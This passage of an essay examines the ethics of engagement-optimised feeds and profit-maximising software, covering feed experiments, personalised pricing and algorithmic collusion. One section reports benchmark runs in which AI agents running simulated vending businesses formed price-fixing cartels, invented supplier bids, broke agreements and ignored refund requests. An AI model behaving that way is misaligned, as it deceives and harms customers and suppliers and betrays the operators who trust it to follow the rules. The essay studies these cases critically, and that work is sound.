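| | Chance of a click | Chance of a comment | Expected minutes | Score if a comment counts 5 | Score if a comment counts 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cousin's holiday video | 0.30 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| A politician insulting her opponents | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 2.10 |

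The reader hasn't changed and neither have the forecasts. She now sees the politician first because somebody raised the weight on comments.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook made a change of this sort in January 2018. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family over passive viewing, and said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. Meaningful interaction was arguably a better goal than minutes watched.

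The metric was a points system. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz, *Wall Street Journal*, 2021) described it using leaked internal documents. A like earned a post 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare with no added text earned 5, and a substantial comment earned 30. Facebook adjusted the points for how close the two people interacting were.

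A long comment is good evidence of a meaningful exchange when cousins are discussing a wedding, but strangers also write long comments when they are furious. According to Hagey and Horwitz, Facebook's own researchers warned that publishers and political parties were turning towards outrage to win points in the feed's ranking. One party in Poland estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change to the ranking. If so, the metric failed causally, because rewarding comments changed what a comment was evidence of, and adversarially, because other people adapted to the reward.

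The angry-face emoji had a similar history. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus, *Washington Post*, 2021) reported that Facebook began counting every emoji reaction as five likes in 2017, then cut the weight on anger in stages until it reached zero in 2020. The company's data scientists found that people then saw less misinformation and were no less active on the site. The weight on anger seems to have done harm for three years without benefiting the company.

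These accounts rest on documents that a critic of Facebook chose to leak. The company replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed. Evidence from outside the company fits the leaked memos but can't confirm them. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) linked hostility towards the other political side to higher engagement on Facebook and Twitter in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*. They stress that their results are correlational and can't show how much the companies' ranking contributed.

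### The defence of engagement

The best argument for ranking by engagement is that what people use shows what they value. Economists have usually trusted what people do over what they say, because people can say they want something without giving anything up for it. A man who tells a survey that he wants documentaries and then watches football every evening may just be giving the answer that sounds better. A feed that learns from his viewing can also adapt to him in more detail than any questionnaire would allow.

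A defender can add that engagement pays for the service. Advertisers buy attention, so a student with no spare income gets the same feed as a millionaire. The defender can also call the alternative paternalistic, since an engineer in California has no right to decide that the man's football is bad for him.

The funding argument justifies earning enough to run the service, which may require much less than the maximum engagement. The charge of paternalism is fair if a company demotes football because its staff look down on it, but not if it does so because the man has asked for less of it. Respecting his choices includes respecting that request, as well as what he chooses while scrolling at midnight.

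The remaining claim, that people's use of a feed shows that they value it, is partly empirical. It fails to the extent that people use a feed in ways they would reject on reflection, or only because others use it.

### Attention, addiction and harm to others

James Williams, a former Google strategist turned philosopher, argues in *Stand Out of Our Light* (2018) that people lose more than time to distraction. A woman picks up her phone to check a train time and puts it down twenty minutes later without having checked it. If this happens every day, she doesn't get round to the Italian she meant to learn. Williams thinks the worst harm is that she may lose the habit of reflection she needs to decide whether Italian is worth learning. Each interruption is too small to complain about, which helps to explain why people put up with them.

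In *Ethics of the Attention Economy*, Vikram Bhargava and Manuel Velasquez (2021) argue that a company wrongs users by addicting them to its platform, because it harms them in a way that is both demeaning and exploitative. Unlike a cigarette, a feed adapts to each user. Addicted users' own clicks supply the information that makes the feed harder for them to leave, and the company profits from their help. Bhargava and Velasquez also argue that the business model gives companies a strong incentive to addict users, whatever their staff intend.

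In *Is the Attention Economy Noxious?* (2020), Clinton Castro and Adam Pham assess the attention market as a whole. They apply four tests that the philosopher Debra Satz devised for troubling markets such as the sale of kidneys: whether people trade with little knowledge or control, whether they trade from a vulnerable position, whether the trade badly harms them, and whether it badly harms society. They conclude that the attention economy is noxious in Satz's sense. That is a reason to consider regulating it, though Satz does not think every noxious market should be illegal.

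Unlike a novel, a feed has no end and can change what comes next for each user after tracking where they hesitated. These differences support Bhargava and Velasquez's argument about compulsive users, even though few people think novelists wrong their readers by trying to keep them reading past midnight. The differences give little reason to object to a feed that someone enjoys for half an hour and closes, so whether a feed may be optimised for engagement depends largely on how much of its use is compulsive.

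### Two selves and one viewing record

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models each user as two selves. One decides on reflection, weighing a video against what else she could be doing, while the other impulsively watches whatever comes next. The company wants to serve the reflective self but sees only how long the user stays.

A simplified version shows how this works. Each video costs the viewer 1 point of time. While she is interested, a video is worth 3 points to her, and after each one there is a probability $q$ that her interest lasts. Once it has gone, further videos are worth nothing and she would like to stop. But after every video, impulse takes over with probability $p$ and she watches another one anyway. On average she watches $1/(1-q)$ videos that she values and $p/(1-p)$ that she regrets, so a visit is worth

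$$U = \frac{2}{1-q} - \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

| Feed | $q$ | $p$ | Valued videos | Regretted videos | Videos watched | Worth of a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| More compulsive | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| Very compulsive | 0.8 | 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| Slightly more still | 0.8 | 0.92 | 5 | 11.5 | 0 (she stays away) | −1.5 if she came |
| More interesting | 0.9 | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 19 |

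The viewer is much better off in the last row than in the first, with nearly twice the engagement. In the third row, engagement is more than double that of the first, but she gets almost nothing out of the visit. In this example, a change helps her if it adds more than one valued video for every two regretted ones, but the company records only the combined total of valued and regretted videos.

The fourth row is the most awkward for a team that tests one small change at a time. Each change that makes the app more compulsive raises viewing, until a visit is no longer worth making and the user gives up the app altogether. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan describe users who go "cold turkey" in this way after a long period of rising engagement.

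The model depends on the viewer foreseeing her own impulses. If she doesn't, she will keep opening an app that she would be better off deleting, and the company won't get the warning that her sudden departure would have given. The model also ranks the viewer's considered preferences above her impulses. That is usually reasonable, but a plan to spend the evening reading something educational isn't always wiser than an impulse to laugh at videos with her sister.

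### What people say they want

If engagement closely matched reflective preference, a feed built to maximise engagement should be full of posts that people say they want. Milli and colleagues tested this on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Each user then read these posts in random order and said of each whether they wanted to see posts like it.

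Participants preferred the engagement ranking overall, but by a negligible 0.06 standard deviations. They liked its political posts less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations, and those posts expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.75. Across all posts, the ranking also raised hostility to the other political side by 0.24 standard deviations, and people came away feeling worse about that side. The comparison favoured Twitter's ranking, because a chronological feed is not ordered by what users want. Even so, Twitter's internal tests had shown that people spend more time on the ranked feed.

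The ranked posts led participants to report more of every emotion: happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety. The researchers had expected the posts to leave people happier and less angry, since a pleasant feed should bring people back.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the personal values of 715 Americans with the values expressed in posts on their X feeds, using a standard list of 19 values such as tradition, caring and security. The accounts people followed fitted their values fairly well (average rank correlation 0.30), but X's ranking tended to promote the posts that fitted less well (correlation −0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and a second study found a slightly positive correlation for Republicans.

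Replies may explain part of this. People in the sample reposted and liked things that agreed with their values, but their replies had almost no relation to their values, and Democrats replied slightly more to posts that conflicted with theirs. Replies made up only 6.8% of recorded engagement, yet X's published weights count a predicted reply up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. So a user who keeps arguing with posts she dislikes may be causing the system to show her more of them. Epstein and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis that still needs a causal test, and their engagement records come from only 149 people. A person can also deeply value caring without wanting to read posts about it, so a mismatch between users' values and those expressed in their feeds is weaker evidence of dissatisfaction than Milli and colleagues' direct question.

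### Self-control and collective traps

Answering a survey commits people to nothing, as the defender of engagement says. *Digital Addiction* (2022), by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, reports what people did when they had a way to restrain themselves. In an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users, some received an app that let them set daily limits on their future screen time. These participants had no financial reason to use the app and could have ignored it. Over twelve weeks, they cut their use of social media and similar apps by 22 minutes a day, or about 16%.

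This is also evidence of revealed preference, but it supports the opposite conclusion. The researchers paid other participants to reduce their use for a few weeks, and those participants kept using their phones less after the payments stopped, which suggests that social media use is habit-forming. Using an economic model fitted to the results, the researchers estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. This estimate depends more on the model's assumptions than the 16% figure does. If it is roughly right, about two-thirds of use is not a failure of self-control, which weakens the harshest critics' case. It would also mean that a company that maximises time spent gets nearly a third of that time from people who wish they had stopped.

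In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel, Rafael Jiménez-Durán and Christopher Roth found a different weakness in the argument from use. They asked American college students how much money they would want to leave a platform for four weeks while everyone else stayed. The average was \$59 for TikTok and \$47 for Instagram, which would usually be taken to mean that the platforms are worth at least that much to them. They then asked about a case in which the other students left too. The average student would pay \$28 to have everyone off TikTok, herself included, and \$10 to have everyone off Instagram.

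Much of the \$59 was therefore compensation for missing out on what everyone else was doing. Each student acts sensibly in staying, even though many would prefer that the platform didn't exist. Measures of individual use can't capture this harm, even if a company carefully filters out impulsive use, because the harm comes from how many other people use the platform. Students on one kind of campus may feel this pressure more than older people do, and spending four weeks off TikTok is different from living in a world without it.

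### What Netflix can and can't infer

The most favourable evidence for engagement comes from a subscription service, where customers can cancel. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 8.56 million Netflix subscribers in early 2025. For 60 days, one group kept a frozen version of the recommender while the other received each improvement as Netflix released it. The improvements raised viewing hours by 0.37% and the number of different titles watched by 1.2%.

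The researchers judged whether the extra viewing was worthwhile by checking whether people kept watching what they started and whether they gave it a thumbs-up. Subscribers with the newer system found 1.3% more titles that they watched for at least 30 minutes (or to the end, if shorter), and gave 0.57% more positive ratings. But the share of their plays that passed these tests fell slightly. In the two-self model, this means the new system added valued titles along with some that people cared for less. Aridor and colleagues suggest that people who watch more go further down their own list of preferences, which would explain the fall without anybody being worse off. They couldn't determine statistically whether the newly played titles were better or worse matches.

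*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) used viewing records from two million Netflix users to estimate how simpler recommenders would affect engagement. Engagement would fall by 4% with the method Netflix used a decade earlier, by 12% if everyone saw the most popular titles, and by 16% if the recommendations were random. Netflix employed most of the researchers, so they had good reason to describe these figures as benefits to viewers, but they "refrain from making precise claims" about what recommendations are worth to users.

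Their reason applies well beyond Netflix. The model represents a recommendation as a bonus that makes a title more likely to be chosen, and leaves open where the bonus comes from. It might come from saving someone a long search for a film she will love, or equally from showing a tempting thriller to someone who had meant to go to bed. Viewing records would look the same in both cases. Netflix treats engagement as a proxy for whether subscribers stay. A paying customer's decision to stay is better evidence of the service's value to her than the minutes she spends watching, although people also keep paying out of habit.

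### Do the alternatives work?

#### Asking people

Milli and colleagues cite a workshop at which 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that many of the platforms already predict users' survey answers and use the predictions in ranking, and that this can improve retention. Engagement still dominates the ranking, partly because a platform collects thousands of clicks for each survey answer.

To test the effect of giving surveys a larger role, Milli and colleagues re-ranked each participant's posts by how much the participant said she wanted them. The posts in the resulting feed were happier, less angry and less partisan. But nearly all of the improvement came from removing posts by the reader's political opponents and attacks on her own side, while attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level. Ranking by what readers say they want may therefore make a feed more polite overall,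 but leave only the hostility that comes from the reader's own side.

This exploratory analysis had about twenty posts per person to choose from, and Twitter's ranking had picked half of them. A larger pool might have contained civil posts from opponents that the reader would have welcomed. When the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without hostility, they sharply reduced attacks on opponents without tilting the feed towards the reader's own side. But this tie-break adds a goal that the reader didn't state, and somebody has to justify adding it.

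#### Judging quality

A company can also rank by a judgement of quality, its own or someone else's. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Kevin Roose, Mike Isaac and Sheera Frenkel, *New York Times*, 2020) describes Facebook's attempt. The company surveyed users on whether posts were good or bad for the world, trained a model to predict the answers, and demoted the posts it predicted people would call bad. Harmful posts became less visible, but people opened Facebook less often. The team then tried a weaker version, which left more of the harmful posts in place but did not reduce visits, and Facebook adopted it. The company had a better metric and chose to apply it less strongly, so its difficulty was with the goal.

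#### Ranking by cross-group approval

Another proposal, which its supporters call bridging, is to favour posts that people on opposing sides both like. Suppose 90% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve of one post, and 45% of each approve of another. The first post wins on average approval, 50% to 45%, but the second wins if posts are ranked by approval in the less enthusiastic group, 45% to 10%. Like ranking bus plans by how well they serve the worse-served half of the city, ranking posts this way involves a value judgement. It favours posts that offend neither side, so it can rank a true and important post lower because it offends one of them.

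#### Experiments on real feeds

Since 2023, researchers have tested several of these ideas on people's own feeds without needing a platform's permission.

The simplest alternative to ranking a feed for engagement is to show posts in chronological order. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a browser extension to reorder 1,256 people's X feeds. A language model scored political posts for eight antidemocratic or hostile attitudes. The extension moved posts showing at least four of these attitudes down the feed for some participants and added more such posts for others.

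The largest test, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), followed 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 presidential election. Each participant saw either the ordinary feed or one of five alternatives, three of which the team had selected through an open competition.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Feelings about the parties | Engagement |
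|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranked feed switched on | No significant change in hostility | Up 0.14 standard deviations |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranked feed switched off | No significant change in hostility | Down 0.06, not significant |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down | 2.1 degrees warmer to the other party, on a 100-degree scale | No significant change |
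| Stray and colleagues | Five alternatives, pooled | Gap between the parties 1.5 degrees smaller | Facebook down 22 seconds a day, Reddit down 12, X up 19 |

The effects are small and about the same size in two independent experiments. Stray and colleagues compare theirs to about two and a half years of the rise in American partisan hostility. They expect the effect to be larger if a platform made the change for everybody, because they could alter only desktop feeds and because politicians and journalists would adapt to what the new ranking promoted. Facebook's experience with comments makes such adaptation plausible, and it is also a reason to expect people to game the new signal.

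The headline result could be due to chance. The team tested ten main outcomes, and the effect on hostility was significant at the conventional 5% level. Even if none of the alternatives had any effect, ten independent tests would produce at least one such result 40% of the time. All five alternatives moved hostility in the same direction, which supports the finding, but only two had a significant effect on their own. One promoted constructive posts and demoted insulting ones, and the other inserted news from 95 credible outlets of varied politics. The feed that ranked posts by predicted cross-group approval had no significant effect on hostility on its own, and it reduced time on X.

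Participants with altered feeds also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. The drop came mostly from the added news and from posts that challenged political stereotypes, and Stray and colleagues suspect that both displaced posts people wanted. They found no effect on well-being, empathy for opponents or support for political violence. People who received extra news did no better on a test of news knowledge. Piccardi and colleagues' participants reported less anger and sadness while using the altered feed, but not in the survey afterwards.

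X's ranking may still have done harm, despite Gauthier and colleagues' null result on hostility. People who moved from the chronological to the ranked feed shifted towards conservative positions on policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine, by around 0.1 standard deviations. Moving people from the ranked to the chronological feed did not reverse this. They kept following the activist accounts that they had begun to follow when the ranking promoted them. So an experiment that only switches a feed's ranking off can miss effects that began when it was switched on.

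On X, people spent more time with the altered feeds than with the company's own, which suggests that X wasn't even maximising time very well. These results don't show that healthier feeds would ruin a company, or that changing the signal a feed is optimised for makes people happier.

### What an adult's feed may maximise

Engagement forecasts seem acceptable as one input to an adult's feed, because they are often the best evidence of things like which football team she supports. Total time spent is much harder to defend as the objective, because the company then gains as much from a minute she regrets as from one she enjoys. A company that took its stated goal seriously would estimate how much of the time added by each change to the feed comes from people who say they want to stop, and would reject the change if most of it does.

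A platform might reply that its adult users have agreed to the arrangement. In Gauthier and colleagues' sample, 76% of people were on X's ranked feed when the experiment began, but that feed was the default, and staying with a default is weak evidence of consent. The reply would be stronger if people could choose another ranking in a few seconds and the app saved their choice. Even then, one person's consent doesn't justify harm to people outside the platform, or to the students who stay on it only because other students do.

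### Children

The defence is much weaker for children. The argument from use assumes that the user's choices deserve deference, and few people think a nine-year-old's appetite should set her diet. The charge of paternalism also fails, because adults have a duty to look after a child's interests. In the two-self model, a user can stay away from a feed if she foresees the impulse that would keep her watching, and a child is less able to foresee it.

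The studies by Milli, Piccardi, Stray and their colleagues all recruited adults, so they can't establish how any ranking affects children. The US Surgeon General's 2023 advisory, *Social Media and Youth Mental Health*, cites a finding that adolescents who spent more than three hours a day on social media had twice the risk of symptoms of depression and anxiety. But adolescents may use social media more because they are already unhappy. *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. Technology use could still seriously harm a minority of them, even though the average association is small.

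When the users are children, this kind of uncertainty counts against the company. The company runs the experiments, holds the data and doesn't need to maximise a child's viewing time, so it should have to show that maximising it is safe, whatever courts and regulators later require. Until it has shown this, it could leave predicted viewing time out of children's rankings, end sessions at a natural stopping point and send no notifications at night.

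A sixteen-year-old has a serious claim to read about politics, and a gay teenager in a small town may find friends online whom he can't find at school. Teenagers can still do both with a less compulsive ranking. Age checks are a bigger problem, since they may require every adult to hand over proof of identity. A company could avoid most of these checks by making the less compulsive feed the default for everyone and letting adults opt out.

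Leaving the matter to parents won't be enough. A girl whose mother keeps her off an app that the whole class uses is in the same position as the students Bursztyn and colleagues studied, who wanted \$59 to quit by themselves but would have paid for everyone to quit together.

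## May a system be optimised for revenue?

Companies want engagement mainly because they can sell it to advertisers or turn it into subscriptions, and many optimise their systems for revenue directly. Such systems set a shop's prices, choose the advertisement beside an answer, or run a small business with instructions to increase its bank balance. A payment is better evidence of value than a minute of viewing, but revenue also rises when customers misunderstand the price or have no alternative.

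Revenue is a proxy, because owners usually want profit, which is revenue minus costs. Suppose a shop buys kettles for \$20 each. At \$30 it sells 10, for \$300 in revenue and \$100 in profit. At \$18 it sells 25, so revenue rises to \$450 but the shop loses \$50. Software that maximised revenue would choose the \$18 price. Optimising for profit instead would match the owners' goal more closely, but it would not settle whether that goal is permissible.

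### The case for profit

The best-known defence is by the economist Milton Friedman (1970), whose *A Friedman doctrine* treats a company executive as an employee of the owners, who generally want "as much money as possible while conforming to the basic rules of the society". Those rules include law and "ethical custom", and they forbid deception and fraud. Friedman argues that an executive who holds down prices to fight inflation is spending other people's money. In effect he taxes shareholders, customers or staff although nobody elected him, and he cannot tell from his job whether his lower price will reduce inflation.

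This argument is about authority, so it allows for goals other than profit. The founders of a hospital can tell its manager to provide care instead of earning a profit, and a sole proprietor may spend his own money on any cause he likes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* reports two replies to the argument. One is that shareholders own shares, not the firm. The other is that managers never promised to run the firm for shareholders alone.

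Jensen (2001), in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function*, argues that firms should maximise their market value because this serves social welfare. The argument starts from logic: purposeful behaviour needs a single objective, because nobody can maximise in more than one dimension at once. A weighted sum of wages and dividends would also meet that requirement, so Jensen justifies choosing market value with a claim from economics. Social welfare is greatest when every firm maximises its total market value, provided there are no monopolies and no externalities (costs or benefits that fall on outsiders, such as smoke from a factory). *Shareholder Wealth Maximization and Social Welfare* (2013) examines four arguments linking shareholders' wealth to social welfare and finds all of them weak.

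Stakeholder theorists want managers to create value for everyone with a stake in the firm, including staff, customers and suppliers. Freeman, Wicks and Parmar (2004), in *Stakeholder Theory and “The Corporate Objective Revisited”*, regard profit as the result of doing this well. Contrary to Jensen, they claim that a single objective makes a firm harder to manage, because the world is too complicated for managers always to know how a decision such as hiring a human resources director in Omaha will affect Friday's share price. They also think that managers who answer only to shareholders will find it easier to excuse harm to everyone else.

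Critics of stakeholder theory ask who counts as a stakeholder and what it means to balance their interests. Sundaram and Inkpen (2004), in *Stakeholder Theory and “The Corporate Objective Revisited”: A Reply*, complain that the theory's supporters offer no alternative that evidence could support. A practical worry is that a manager who serves many groups can defend almost any decision by pointing to one of them.

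According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, the philosopher Joseph Heath thinks market competition deserves support because it can lead to Pareto efficiency, a state in which nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. This happens only under demanding conditions, such as well-informed buyers and no monopoly power. In his view, firms should therefore not profit by keeping customers ignorant, passing costs to outsiders or shutting out rivals, even where the law allows it. They may still compete hard. A petrol station owner, for example, can cut his prices without asking how he would feel if the station across the road did the same.

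Heath's rules still allow some serious harm. An efficient market can leave a person destitute if helping him would make anyone else worse off. *What's the Point of Efficiency?* (2024) objects more generally that his approach permits significant harms even when competition is perfect, and that in real markets it requires either too much of firms or too little. The reviewer also wonders why a company would give up lawful profit for the sake of market efficiency.

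### Tactics that no manager approved

All these writers had human managers in mind. Suppose instead that a ticket seller lets software arrange its checkout page and tells it to maximise profit. A month later, the software shows the booking fee only on the last screen, and profit is up 4%. No manager asked for the change to the page or knows about it.

Friedman says only people can have responsibilities, so the duty to follow the rules stays with the executive who installed the software. A human sales manager learns ethical custom by growing up among other people, but the checkout software has only a profit figure and whatever constraints somebody wrote down. An executive who gives software the job of making money therefore has to give it the rules as well, and check that it follows them. Since Friedman rules out deception, he would probably have to reject the hidden fee.

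Jensen's argument becomes less secure as software gets better at finding profit, particularly in the markets where companies most want to apply his argument. His claim about social welfare assumes that the market has no monopolies or externalities, but a thorough search for profit will find whatever flaws the market has. The software's objective counts a dollar from hiding a fee the same as a dollar from finding a cheaper supplier.

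Freeman and colleagues would rely on the manager's judgement, but software may try thousands of tactics in a month, and she can't judge the ones she never sees. She could add customers' and employees' interests to the objective, but she would then need weights for them, which stakeholder theory doesn't provide.

Heath's approach is the easiest to apply here, because a reviewer can ask where a gain came from even if nobody foresaw the tactic that produced it. The extra 4% came from buyers who knew less about the price when they chose their seats, so the company should give it up. Someone still has to notice the gain and trace its cause, and doing so loses the company money.

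### An agent with a vending machine

Andon Labs, an AI safety company, tests AI agents by giving each one a simulated vending machine business to run for a year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent manages stock and prices, negotiates with suppliers, some of them adversarial, and deals with failed deliveries and refund requests. Its only score is its bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that the instruction was, in essence, to maximise that balance.

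In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 turned a starting balance of \$500 into \$8,017, compared with \$5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 and \$3,591 for OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2. Futurism reports that Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in a separate "Arena" version, in which several agents run machines at the same location.

The conduct of later Claude models did not improve steadily. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, though less than its predecessors, and that it earned less. Deceptive bargaining returned with Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes the model telling a supplier about a made-up lower quote from a competing distributor. It also planned to turn a rival into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate his prices. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of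 12 runs.

In July, three models ran competing vending businesses on a simulated San Francisco street and could email one another under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, \$11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) counts 11 broken agreements.

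Breaking a price-fixing agreement is good for customers, so the number of broken deals is a poor measure of bad conduct. A few of the invented bids might also be defensible. The philosopher Thomas Carson allows a negotiator to misstate her position if she has good reason to think the other side is doing so, and some of the simulated suppliers are adversarial. His exception does not excuse ignoring a customer who is owed a refund.

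A simulation can show that a model is able to find these tactics and will use them under a particular instruction, but not how often the same model would cheat a real supplier. The model may treat the exercise as a game in which bluffing is normal. The reported instruction was also to make as much money as possible, without the other half of Friedman's formula, which is to follow the rules of society. A further test could add those rules to the instruction and measure how much the balance falls.

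Opus 4.8 may have earned less partly because it is less capable. It also did worse on Blueprint-Bench 2, a test of drawing floor plans from photographs, in which there is nobody to deceive. Honesty may also have reduced its earnings, and if so, a company that chose its agent by final balance would tend to pick a dishonest one.

### Personalised prices

Price discrimination means charging people different amounts according to what they are willing to pay. Student discounts are a familiar case. Suppose a company sells a meal kit that costs it \$10 to supply, and has three possible customers. If it must charge everyone the same, its best price is \$28, at which Ana and Ben buy and it makes \$36. Now suppose software estimates what each customer would pay and charges a little less. (The figures are invented.)

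| | Most they would pay | Benefit at a single price of \$28 | Personalised price | Benefit at that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | \$40 | \$12 | \$36 | \$4 |
| Ben | \$28 | \$0 | \$24 | \$4 |
| Cal | \$16 | \$0 (doesn't buy) | \$14 | \$2 |
| All customers | | \$12 | | \$10 |
| Company's profit | | \$36 | | \$44 |

Ben and Cal gain, and Cal can afford the kit for the first time. Ana loses \$8, and the customers as a group lose \$2. The total benefit, including profit, rises from \$48 to \$54 because the company now sells to Cal as well. More generally, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, price discrimination increases social welfare if it enables producers to sell more. Without Cal, the software would only move money from Ana to Ben and the company.

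More accurate software would be worse for all three customers. If it predicted exactly what each would pay, it would charge them \$40, \$28 and \$16, and their benefit would fall to zero while profit rose to \$54. The sum of the two would stay the same.

Whether Ana has a complaint depends partly on why she would pay \$40. If she is rich, the pricing resembles a discount for poorer customers. If she has a sick child and no car, she is being charged more because she has no alternative. The purchase data may look the same in both cases. Price gouging, a sharp rise in the price of necessities during an emergency, raises the same difficulty. Defenders say that high prices discourage hoarding and attract new sellers, while critics call it exploitation because the buyer can't reasonably refuse. Pricing software may triple the price of water overnight after a flood because demand rose, without the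 deliberate decision a shopkeeper would have to make.

There is better evidence of what companies can do than of what they actually do. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published initial findings on "surveillance pricing", based on documents from six firms that supply pricing tools or advice. They found that the tools could use a shopper's location, browsing history, mouse movements and abandoned baskets. The firms had at least 250 clients. To protect confidential information, the staff used hypothetical examples. In one, a website identifies someone as a new parent and shows the more expensive baby thermometers on the first page, so that shopper may pay more even if each thermometer costs the same for everyone.

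In December 2025, Consumer Reports and two advocacy groups published a study of prices on Instacart, an American grocery delivery service. More than 400 volunteers checked the prices of the same products at the same time. About three-quarters of the products appeared at more than one price, and the highest price was up to 23% above the lowest. Instacart said the differences came from randomised tests and did not depend on personal data, and it ended the tests later that month. If its account is right, the prices weren't personalised, but random price tests also show a company how much it can charge, and the shoppers in these tests didn't know that others were paying less.

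Secrecy is the easiest wrong to avoid in personalised pricing. A retailer that shows its standard price next to each personal price can still offer some customers a discount, but will find it hard to charge others more than the standard. Showing both prices is a reasonable constraint on software that sets prices for profit, and a stronger one than a notice that prices may vary. The European Union has also been considering limits.

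### Collusion without an agreement

In the vending machine simulation, the agents proposed price-fixing by email, as human managers might. Pricing software can also reach high prices without exchanging messages.

Take two petrol stations that each set a high or low price every day. If both charge the high price, each earns \$1,000 a day, and if both charge the low price, each earns \$600. If only one is cheap, it earns \$1,400 and the other \$200. On any single day, a station does better by charging the low price, whatever the other does. Now suppose each station's software has learned to answer a price cut with two days of low prices before going back up. Undercutting gains \$400 today and loses \$400 on each of the next two days. If a dollar tomorrow is worth $\delta$ dollars today, undercutting doesn't pay as long as

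$$400(\delta + \delta^2) > 400,$$

which is true when $\delta$ is above about 0.62. Hardly any business discounts tomorrow's money that steeply, so both prices stay high. Drivers pay for it, although neither owner has spoken to the other.

Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple programs can learn this by trial and error. Each program kept a table of how profitable each price had proved after each combination of recent prices, and experimented less as time went on. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could not communicate. The researchers measured the result as

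$$\Delta = \frac{\pi - \pi_N}{\pi_M - \pi_N},$$

where $\pi$ is the average profit, $\pi_N$ the profit under ordinary competition and $\pi_M$ the profit if the firms acted as one monopoly. With two firms, $\Delta$ was typically between 70% and 90%.

When one program was forced to cut its price for a single round, the other cut its own price in response, and then both prices gradually climbed back. This response makes undercutting unprofitable, which suggests that prices were not high simply because the programs had failed to learn how to compete.

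The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds in a stable, simulated market, which no real shop could provide. Language models start with what they learned in training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents based on GPT-4 set prices against each other, instructing them to seek long-run profit without mentioning collusion. Prices rose above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds. The wording of the instructions had a large effect, with a warning against undermining profitability leading to higher prices than a reminder that cheaper products sell more. A manager could write either instruction without suspecting that it affects competition.

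Evidence from real markets is harder to get, because companies rarely announce which software they use. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred from price movements which German petrol stations had adopted pricing algorithms. In places with just two stations, profit margins rose when both stations appeared to have adopted an algorithm, but not when only one station had. Tacit collusion would produce this pattern.

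Every defence of profit described above excludes this result. Friedman requires open and free competition, Jensen assumes no monopoly in his claim about welfare, and Heath would forbid firms to exploit market power even without an agreement between them. But each owner can truthfully say that he only told his software to maximise his own profit. Before using the software, he could repeat the researchers' test by running it against a copy of itself, forcing one price cut and checking whether the copy retaliates. He could also stop the software from reacting to rivals' prices, but then it could not match a competitor's discount, and matching discounts is how competition normally helps customers.

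### Advertisements in a chatbot

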